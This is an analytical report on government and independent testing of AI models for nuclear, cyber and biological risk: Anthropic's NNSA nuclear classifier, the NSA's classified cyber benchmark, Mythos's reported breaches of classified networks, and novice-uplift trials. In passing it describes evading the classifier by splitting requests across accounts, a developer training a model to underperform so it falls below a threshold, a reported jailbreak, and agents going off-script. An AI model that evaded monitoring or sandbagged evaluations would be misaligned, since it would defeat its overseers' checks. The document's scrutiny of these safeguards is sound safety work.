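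### What 96 per cent accuracy means

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. In the test with invented prompts, it labelled 96.2 per cent of them correctly. It caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, so all its errors were harmful prompts it missed. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported the errors as harmless conversations labelled harmful, but Axios later corrected the story.

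The announcement gives percentages but not the numbers of prompts, which can be estimated from the published rates. If all the errors were misses, dividing the overall error rate (3.8 per cent) by the miss rate (5.2 per cent) shows that about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful. A set of 316 prompts fits these figures, with 231 harmful prompts, of which the classifier caught 219 and missed 12, and 85 benign prompts, all of which it passed. A slightly larger set with 13 misses would also fit.

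The test was small. Even if the invented prompts were a fair sample of real ones, catching 219 of 231 would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 91 to 97 per cent. The classifier wrongly flagged none of the 85 harmless conversations, but one that wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of such conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result.

The false-alarm rate matters because almost nobody who talks to Claude is trying to build a nuclear weapon. Suppose 100 conversations in every million are dangerous, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the classifier catches 95 of them. The table shows the result for different false-alarm rates.

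| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms per million conversations | Dangerous conversations caught | Share of flags that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 3.5 in 100 | 35,000 | 95 | 0.3% |

The test of 85 benign prompts cannot distinguish between these rows. In the last row, a reviewer would have to read about 370 flagged conversations to find a dangerous one. To show with reasonable confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, Anthropic would have needed to test about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

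The overall accuracy figure is even less informative, because it depends on the mix of harmful and benign prompts. A program that called everything benign would score about 27 per cent on Anthropic's test, where most prompts were harmful, but 99.99 per cent on the imaginary million conversations.

The classifier soon produced false alarms in real use. When Anthropic ran it on a percentage of Claude's traffic, it flagged conversations about nuclear weapons that turned out to be about Middle East events then in the news. Anthropic uses a second step, called hierarchical summarisation, to review several flagged conversations together. With that added context, the second step correctly identified these as discussions of current affairs.

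A false alarm of this kind does little harm if a second check removes it before anyone acts on it, so the classifier can be useful even if its real false-alarm rate is well above zero. Anthropic has not published how many real conversations the classifier flagged or how many of those flags remained after the second check, and both numbers are needed to judge the whole system.

Anthropic's best evidence from real use comes from its own red-teamers. Some of them, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged the prompts. This was a fairer test than the invented prompts because the red-teamers were not trying to test the classifier, but they were still Anthropic employees imagining what a dangerous user would write.

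Misses are much harder to study in real traffic than false alarms. Someone can review a flagged conversation and decide whether the flag was right. To find a dangerous conversation that the classifier passed as harmless, Anthropic would have to read a large sample of the millions it did not flag. The 5.2 per cent miss rate therefore comes only from invented prompts, and the company has no comparable figure for real users.

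The miss rate for a determined adversary could be higher. Someone who expects monitoring might spread a project over many accounts, or ask only questions that make sense in a university course. Anthropic generated its prompts from the NNSA's examples and built the classifier from the NNSA's indicators, so the test mostly measured whether the classifier recognises what the NNSA had already thought of. Anthropic also did not say whether it used new prompts after each round of adjustments. If it reused old ones, part of the final score reflects corrections to mistakes on those same prompts.

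The test also did not measure what Claude knows. A classifier can correctly flag a user's question whether Claude's reply would have been accurate, wrong or a refusal. The 96 per cent figure describes only this safeguard, and there is still no public figure for the danger it is meant to prevent.

### The experts' doubts

Nuclear and AI experts disagreed about the project's value in the WIRED article. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. She argued that if Anthropic had not trained Claude on sensitive nuclear data, a reassuring result from the NNSA would be weak evidence that the testing was thorough, because the model may have had nothing dangerous to reveal. In her view, a classifier built on such a result and on common nuclear knowledge would fall well short of a real safeguard.

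Her objection is strongest against any claim that the tests show Claude to be safe. It is less damaging to the classifier, which could recognise a worrying request even if Claude could not answer it. But it does raise a problem with the indicators, because the NNSA drew on its red-teaming of models much weaker than today's when it wrote them. Conversations with a weak model may not show what a dangerous conversation with a strong one looks like.

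Anthropic replied that much of its safety work prepares for future risks, and gave the classifier as an example. That is a reasonable defence of building it early, though in making it the company conceded that it was not claiming to have found a present danger.

Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that grew out of the Manhattan Project, was more sympathetic. He did not find current models very worrying in most cases, but he thought it sensible to prepare because nobody knows what models will be able to do in five years. He could imagine a model helping someone combine information scattered across many physics papers. He also said secrecy made it hard to know how much difference the classifier had made, and he wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risk it had in mind.

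People have long argued about whether secrecy is the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed one on paper from public information. The government classified his work. Nobody built his design, and a builder would still need nuclear material, equipment and skilled people.

The Phillips case can support either side. If a student could get that far in a library, a chatbot may add little to what a determined person can already find. But a model could also help people without a physics student's training or patience get as far. The NNSA could partly settle the question by comparing what Claude gives people with what they can already find, and it may have done so. Any such comparison is secret, so critics and defenders have to argue without it.

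Anthropic could let outsiders check more of the test without anything being declassified. It could publish the exact counts, the benign prompts and the date of the final test, and state whether the prompts were new to the classifier. An uncleared statistician could then check the arithmetic and look for harmless subjects that the test had left out. The public would still have to trust the NNSA or a cleared reviewer on whether the agency had labelled the harmful prompts correctly.

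### The partnership in 2026

Anthropic described the classifier as one of its "past projects" with the Energy Department in its announcement about the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in scientific research. It said it hoped to expand its work with the department.

In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then confirmed that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk". The dispute had nothing to do with nuclear testing of AI models, but an NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

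The order has since lost much of its force. Anthropic's status as a federal contractor became active again on 12 June, and the Federal Communications Commission, a civilian agency, restarted a pilot of Claude in July, according to Jack Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*. On 27 August a federal judge sided with the company in its dispute with the military. A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signalled that relations were improving, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026).

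Neither the Energy Department nor Anthropic appears to have announced the outcome of the review or a return to nuclear testing. A change in Anthropic's system cards may be a sign that testing has not resumed. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, from November, has a section on radiological and nuclear risks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, has sections on chemical and biological evaluations but lists none on nuclear ones.

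This does not show that the NNSA stopped testing Claude. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy between the two dates, and its main weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons. The tests could be continuing in secret, or Anthropic could be reporting on them elsewhere. But the contents list of the 2026 system card gives no sign that the company's most capable models have ever undergone a classified nuclear test, and neither Anthropic nor the NNSA is required to announce one.

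The classifier is less vulnerable to a political quarrel than the tests. Anthropic has the indicators and the program, and can keep using both without the government's help. But it needs the NNSA to update the indicators and check new labels, so the classifier would gradually become outdated during a long break. A break would stop the red-teaming at once, and each new Claude model would get no nuclear evaluation unless Anthropic started running its own.

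### Other developers

No other AI company has published a comparable account of the NNSA's nuclear testing of its models. OpenAI has close ties with the same laboratories, but they use its models for research. In January 2025 it announced that about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would get access to its models, and that one would run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Some of the work concerns reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. OpenAI said that its researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on AI safety.

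Those cleared researchers show that a developer can have its own staff in classified settings. Their announced role is to review how the laboratories use the models. A weapons scientist who finds ChatGPT helpful with a classified problem learns something about its capabilities, but has not systematically tested whether it would help a terrorist. Anthropic's models have a similar double role, since the company has also introduced Claude at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory.

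CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may have led to classified nuclear tests, but the government has published no nuclear results from them.

Anthropic wanted other developers to copy its approach and promised to share it with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. These companies could probably write a classifier easily, but each would still need the NNSA's specialists to check the classifier's labels, and only the government can decide how much time the specialists spend on that.

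### What the NNSA delegated

Cleared specialists wrote the standard for the classifier, and Anthropic's engineers built the program without needing to see the classified information behind that standard. The NNSA gave them a list, some example prompts and a series of judgements, which were enough to produce a classifier that both sides considered useful. This is good evidence that classified knowledge can guide unclassified work. Requiring a clearance for every engineer on the project would have delayed it and added little.

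However, NNSA staff and specialists from the laboratories ran the dangerous-capability evaluation themselves. They decided what to ask Claude and judged the answers, and Anthropic only supplied the model at that stage. The case is therefore not evidence that an uncleared team could find out whether a model holds dangerous nuclear knowledge that is still secret.

No outside evaluator took part in the published work. Anthropic tested its own safeguard, and the agency that wrote the standard checked the results. An independent group such as METR could have run the classifier on the invented prompts and reported the errors without seeing any classified information, if the NNSA had shared the labels and Anthropic had given the group access. This would have made the figures more credible, and the group might have noticed that 85 benign prompts were too few.

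The nuclear case was also unusually easy to divide in this way. The Energy Department controls Restricted Data, employs or hires the people who understand it, and could decide what to put on the list. If the warning signs had come from a CIA report marked ORCON, the NNSA would have needed the CIA's consent before passing on any of them. Nuclear weapons work is also fairly distinct from most nuclear medicine and power generation, whereas a method for making a vaccine may be very similar to one for making a pathogen.

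Anthropic had no such list when it tried to judge, in its Opus 4.5 system card, whether the model could lift a moderately capable state's biological weapons programme to the level of the best. The company concluded that the model could not, but was less sure than it wanted to be. It said it had a limited understanding of the threat actors and their capabilities, "partly because of information access restrictions".

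## Reports of classified cyber tests of AI models

Hacking ability is easier to test openly than nuclear knowledge, for which testers need classified information mainly to check a model's answers. A tester without a clearance can build a small network with deliberate flaws and see whether a model breaks in. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, nevertheless put a classified test at the centre of US policy on models that can hack.

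The best-known report of a secret cyber test concerns Anthropic's model Mythos. It comes from one senator's account of a conversation and one unnamed official. UK AISI, also a government body, has tested a version of Mythos on simulated networks and published the scores.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for AI developers.

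A benchmark is a set of tasks on which testers can compare models. These tasks are to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", and the agencies must both develop and maintain the process, presumably because tests become too easy as models improve. The agencies must also choose a threshold, and the order defines a "covered frontier model" only as one that passes it. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that the order also leaves unclear who should do the technical work and provides no new money.

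The NSA's Director makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The word could mean deciding where the threshold lies or whether a particular model has passed it. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads it as the final decision about a model, and finds it notable that an intelligence agency makes that decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that nobody outside the process could catch the agency's mistakes.

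Such mistakes can happen without carelessness. Suppose the NSA's benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 60 and a new model solves 62. The model's true success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 72 per cent, so it might well score below 60 on another 100 tasks of the same difficulty. Three badly written tasks could also decide the result. A developer told only that its model is "covered" would not know how close the result was or which tasks to question.

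The order provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers, but only "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to officials. Researchers are the only outsiders this part of the order mentions as possible recipients, and those without clearances would benefit little if the assessments are classified.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under terms that protect the model's confidentiality and the developer's intellectual property. It can also help officials choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, so the public release may come much later.

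An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. A shorter period also leaves less time for testing, and the Congressional Research Service listed insufficient review as one way the scheme could miss a risk.

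Participation is voluntary, but Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test as any other customer could. His claim is weaker for unreleased models, because the agency cannot run its benchmark on a model that the developer has not handed over.

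Section 3 also includes a provision that it does not authorise the government to require a licence, permit or clearance before a developer releases a model. This limit applies only to Section 3, and another provision of the order preserves agencies' existing powers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration forced Anthropic to disable Mythos and a related public model, Fable 5, after a dispute over a reported jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). The order also creates no right that a developer could enforce in court, so a company that disputes the NSA's label cannot rely on the order itself to challenge the label.

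### The framework since August

Officials were already influencing who got new models before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting the model to a small group of vetted partners, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to the testing but disliked the government picking his customers.

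The White House met its 1 August deadline for its AI framework. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others.

Reports differ on how that meeting ended. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* noted that the White House had not announced an agreement and that no participant had described one. Both reports could be accurate if the companies agreed at the meeting but signed nothing.

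Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks but does not clearly define either. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

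If these sources are right, the framework and the order define a covered model differently. The order uses only a model's score on a cyber benchmark. The framework, as the sources described it, also requires the model to be closed, meaning that its developer does not publish the weights. It therefore excludes open models, which are the easiest for outsiders to test. Anyone with enough computing power, including the NSA, can download an open model and run it against a practice network without asking the developer.

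DiMolfetta reported that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on 27 August that his agency wanted access to "all the models". ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reported that the NSA was in talks with the developers of the most advanced systems about carrying out the order. Kosiba did not say whether the scheme was running or whether any company had given the agency an unreleased model. He was talking about getting better AI for the NSA's own work, so his remark does not show that the agency plans to run every model through the benchmark.

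A government letter of 30 October, written in answer to a lawsuit over the framework, is stronger evidence that part of the scheme was operating. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that officials refused to release the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. They also listed 28 records from 25 June to 17 September, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

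The earliest of the emails was sent a day before OpenAI's announcement and five weeks before the framework. It may concern GPT-5.6, though the letter does not say which models the framework covers. The NSA may have had a working threshold by late June, or officials may have chosen partners for a model that nobody had yet measured against one. Officials may also have applied the word "covered" to the June emails only when they drew up the list in October.

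The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it. By then the White House had added a separate voluntary accord with six companies. Those companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House's summary did not mention the classified benchmark.

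### Mythos on classified networks

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing, because it considered the model too good at hacking for general release. The NSA was soon using it, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had labelled Anthropic a security risk, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Unnamed officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the two sides were finalising a classified contract in May to continue that access.

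The claim about classified systems became public on 11 June, when Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Senate hearing that General Joshua Rudd had told him about a test of Mythos. Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. According to Warner, the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours".

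An anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) compared the two accounts. The official said Mythos identified weaknesses in highly sensitive classified systems within hours, but did not say that the model had used them to get in. Intelligence agencies were testing their own networks, and nobody has claimed that an outsider broke in.

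Finding a weakness is useful, but it falls well short of breaking in. An attacker who finds a flaw must still write code that exploits it, get that code to the right machine, gain enough control there and move on to whatever holds the secrets, and any of these steps can fail.

Warner made the remark publicly and under his own name, but his account is second-hand. He did not claim to have seen the test, and Rudd's own words are not public. Warner was also arguing that the government should be able to require tests of models before release, so he had a reason to choose a striking example. But his committee oversees the NSA and its members receive classified briefings, which makes him better informed than almost anyone else who could speak about the test.

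The unnamed official's account may not be independent confirmation, because both accounts could come from the same briefing, with Warner or Rudd having shortened "found a way in" to "broke into". The accounts agree that intelligence agencies ran Mythos against classified systems and that it found weaknesses in hours.

Public evidence makes it believable that Mythos could find some flaws in classified networks, but it does not support "almost all". Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day flaws (ones unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. UK AISI judged Mythos substantially better at attacking computers than any model it had tested before. Classified networks run a lot of ordinary commercial software, so a model that finds flaws in browsers would probably find some there too.

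To judge the result, a reader would need to know where the model started. Agencies keep their most secret networks apart from the internet, so a model that starts on a machine inside one skips the hardest part of the attack. It would also help to know how many systems the agencies tested, whether a skilled operator worked with Mythos, whether anyone was defending the network, and how long a human team took to do the same job. The agencies have published none of this, and Anthropic has not disclosed what the test found.

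Outsiders could not have run the test themselves without clearances, a need-to-know for each network and permission from whoever runs it. Probing the network without that permission would be a crime, and in Section 4 of the same order Trump told prosecutors to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Someone also had to make Mythos work on a closed network. About six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA on using the model for intelligence work, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026). They may know something about the test, but they work for the developer and so are not outsiders.

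Outsiders could not have checked the result afterwards either. The evidence is largely a list of security holes in secret networks, and the agencies would be foolish to release it before fixing them. A researcher who wanted to repeat the test on a copy would need to know how the original networks are set up, which is also secret. The people who could check the result are officials with access to the networks, cleared contractors the agencies let in, and members of Congress the agencies choose to brief.

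Access was unstable even inside the government. By late June, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, the newer version, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). An agency that loses a model halfway through a study cannot finish or repeat it, and the public would not find out.

### UK AISI's simulated networks

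UK AISI tests hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. In one of them, a model has to complete 32 steps in a row to take over the network. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic shared in April completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May the institute reported 6 out of 10 for a newer checkpoint, a copy saved later in training.

A long attack chain is hard to finish because failure at any step can stop the attempt. If every step had the same chance of success and a model could not retry, it would need to succeed about 96 per cent of the time on each step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and about 98 per cent to finish 6 in 10. In real attempts, a model can retry a step or get stuck on the same one every time, but the calculation still shows how a small gain in reliability can double the number of finished attacks.

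Because the institute published the counts, readers can check the strength of the evidence. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 per cent. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five. The May result therefore suggests an improvement but does not establish one. A tester would need about 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of confirming a real difference of that size.

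The public cannot do this calculation for the classified test because it does not know how many systems or attempts "almost all of our classified systems" refers to. The range result of 3 out of 10 is therefore more informative than Warner's sentence about whether Mythos can take over a whole network, even though the classified test used real targets and the range did not.

The institute's staff chose the computers, the flaws and the route between them, so the range could be easier or harder to attack than a real company's network. Readers of the published results have to trust that the staff chose sensibly. A published score also isn't enough to repeat the test, which would require the range itself and the same version of the model.

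Britain's intelligence services also had access to Mythos through UK AISI, according to the Decoder article, and they have published nothing about what they did with it. The NSA does make some of its work on AI public. In October it joined NIST and CISA in publishing ten practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing, as The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* described.

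The closest American equivalent to UK AISI's reports would come from CAISI, which no longer publishes its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. Classification probably does not fully explain the change, since the centre had published assessments of the same kind before.

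### Which parts of a cyber test need secrecy

An attacker could use only some parts of a cyber test. The table sorts all the parts by how much harm publishing them might do.

| Part of the test | Plausible reason for secrecy | What officials could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Real classified networks | Their layout and weaknesses would guide an attacker | The number of systems, where the model started and how long it had |
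| Flaws that nobody has fixed | Anyone could use them | The flaw, once the fix is in place |
| Knowledge of adversaries' methods | It could expose a source or show an adversary what the NSA has noticed | Tasks based on attacks already described in public |
| The threshold | Developers might aim just below it, and rival states would learn what worries the NSA | A description in words, and each developer's own margin |
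| Simulated networks | Later models might train on the solution | A general description of the network, without the solution |
| Scores on simulated networks | They show criminals which model to use | The number of attempts and successes |
| Rules on who decides and how to appeal | No obvious one | All of them |
| Names of trusted partners | The lists come from companies' confidential customer records | The criteria for choosing partners |

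Unpatched flaws have the strongest claim to secrecy, but only until they are fixed. In December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office responded to discoveries by AI companies that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The three offices confirmed the discoveries and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but did not identify the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. On the same day the NSA gave agencies that handle national-security systems a list of steps to take, including isolating equipment they could not fix at once, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. Officials could treat the Mythos test the same way, by publishing their overall conclusion and withholding the flaws.

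Knowledge of adversaries is likely to stay secret for longer. Suppose the NSA has learned from an informant that a foreign hacking group favours a particular way of stealing passwords, and the agency's testers want to know whether a model could carry out the same attack. If the group saw the task, it would know that someone had informed on it. An uncleared tester could not write that task, but she could test many other ways of stealing passwords, and most attacks rely on methods that security companies have already described.

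A contract is enough to protect the solution to a simulated network, so the network can be kept private without being classified. An outside evaluator can therefore build and run one without any contact with a government, as long as a developer gives it the model.

The hardest question is whether the threshold should be secret. A developer who knew it could train a model to do slightly worse on the tasks that count, or release the model just before it improved enough to cross the threshold. But the tasks are already secret, which makes that kind of cheating difficult, and the threshold could be published without revealing them. Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, saw possible reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

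Outsiders would learn little from a pass mark of 60 per cent if they could not see how hard the questions were. The NSA could tie its threshold to something public, for example by covering any model that finishes a cyber range like UK AISI's in at least half its attempts. With ten attempts each, the April version of Mythos would have fallen below this hypothetical threshold and the May checkpoint would have passed it, although the scores do not show that either was better. Outsiders could have told the agency to run more attempts before deciding.

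## Experiments on weapons-related risk done without classified information

Uncleared researchers have gone further in biology than in any other weapons field, because most laboratory methods are public. They rely on unclassified proxy tests, which use public or invented material in place of the secret material a government tester might use. The designers of these tests can publish their methods and results, so outsiders can check far more than they can for the classified tests of Claude or Mythos. Checking whether a proxy gives the same result as a classified test is much harder.

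### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with risky biology took place in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston and gave them eight weeks to learn the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main methods. They worked with adeno-associated virus, which biologists use to carry genes into cells and which is not known to cause disease.

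Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. All participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using chatbots, but no instructions for the tasks. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

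To achieve the main outcome, a participant had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assemble two DNA molecules without errors and produce enough virus. In the chatbot group, 4 of 77 people did all three (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The staff who measured the samples did not know which group each came from, and the team had registered the main outcome before the trial began. It later cut the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original figure, before anyone knew who was in which group.

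So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent with the internet and 40 per cent with chatbots. The trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The smaller outcomes mostly favoured the chatbots. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded against 55 per cent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. More people in the chatbot group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people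 had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Even so, it makes a very large average effect unlikely for beginners using those models.

Chatbots helped least where a beginner could not spot a mistake. In the DNA task, they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with chatbots sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

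The laboratory also removed some obstacles a real attacker would face, since it supplied the equipment and materials and let people practise the steps separately. Developers have released several stronger generations of models since the summer of 2025. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the American company's first openly downloadable model, says the company's own laboratory trials with more capable models are at an early stage.

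A government might read the 5.2 per cent differently because of what it knows about past weapons programmes. The trial stopped when participants had a harmless virus in a tube. If a state programme's records showed that its scientists produced their agent easily and then failed for years at a later stage, help with the early steps would matter less than it seems. Intelligence about hostile groups could suggest that such help matters more, for example if a group had already recruited someone who could do everything except the DNA work. National-security experts sat on the board that advised on the trial's design and approved publication, so this kind of judgement may have had a small, indirect influence on the trial.

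### Much larger gains at a keyboard

Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, gave beginners many of the same models and found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Their paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), compared people who could use several chatbots with people who had only the internet. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, switching between the two conditions. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer design tasks lasting up to 13 hours.

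Chatbots raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical virology, beginners scored 28 per cent with chatbots and 5 per cent without them, while expert virologists without chatbots scored 22 per cent. Asked to divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and reassemble, 78 per cent succeeded with chatbots and 17 per cent without.

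In one long virology task, the chatbot group lost its advantage, scoring 53 per cent while the others scored 58 per cent. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the need to search the literature. If so, the chatbots helped in other tasks largely by finding and digesting published work. The chatbots working alone also outscored the people using them on most of the tests, so a more skilful user would probably have gained more.

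Together with the laboratory trial, these results show that a proxy can differ greatly from the task it stands for, even when nothing is classified. Programmers with a chatbot designed DNA pieces on a screen far better than programmers without one, but students with a chatbot chose the right DNA materials in a laboratory no more often than students without one. The two studies used different people and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but anyone who had seen only the on-screen results would have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory.

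Classified information could help testers decide which of the computer tasks deserve attention. A tester who knew that a particular group had the DNA it wanted but could not grow it would give little weight to the 78 per cent result. Without such information, Zhang and colleagues had to treat their eight sets of tasks as roughly equal signs of danger.

### Question sets written by experts

Most developers cannot run an eight-week trial for each new model, so they test it with sets of questions instead. SecureBio wrote many of the leading biology sets used in 2025 and 2026, some with the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit. In November 2026, Reflection AI tested its model Beam on four SecureBio sets and a chemistry set from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP).

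| Question set | What it covers | Questions used | Human experts | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory biology | 200 | 33% | 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | Interpreting difficult research findings | 96 | 14% | 37.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Fixing problems in virology experiments | 107 | 21.1% | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts | 100 | 31% | 61% |
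| WMDP, chemistry part | General knowledge, synthesis, purchasing and other topics | 408 | None given (guessing scores 25%) | 62.4% |

The experts' scores look low partly because of the marking. In three of the SecureBio sets, each question has four to ten statements, and the person or model must choose all the true ones and no false ones. A question with five statements has 31 possible answers if at least one statement is true, so a guesser would be right about 3 per cent of the time. On at least two of the tests, the experts answered questions matched to their own fields, while each model answered everything. Zhang and colleagues gave their experts 15 to 30 minutes per question and did not let them use chatbots or ask colleagues.

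All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the experts on the human pathogen test, so beating the experts no longer distinguishes one model from another. The models scored between 48 and 61 per cent, and the top five were within one point of each other. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that a model built for programming roughly matched the experts on the virology and pathogen tests too. The same evaluation used ProtocolQA, a set of 82 questions that introduce an error into a published laboratory procedure and ask how to fix it.

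Test writers avoid spreading dangerous knowledge mainly by leaving it out of their questions. The virology test excludes explicitly hazardous material, and WMDP leaves out anything its writers thought too sensitive to publish. Some questions cover closely related knowledge, on the assumption that a model that has it probably has the dangerous knowledge too.

Many test writers also keep their questions private, as Scale AI does with the chemistry test it built with the US government's testing centre. Zhang and colleagues saw the risk of public questions when a few participants found questions from two public sets posted online in full, and they stopped collecting data on one of those sets early. Staff who dealt with participants could not see the answers to the private sets.

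For a separate trial that Reflection AI ran with 20 beginners, the consultancy Nemesys Insights and two outside influenza specialists wrote a marking guide listing 14 things a good laboratory plan should contain. They deliberately left several important points out of the guide so that it would not help an attacker. This was responsible, but it means that a plan would earn no credit for getting those points right.

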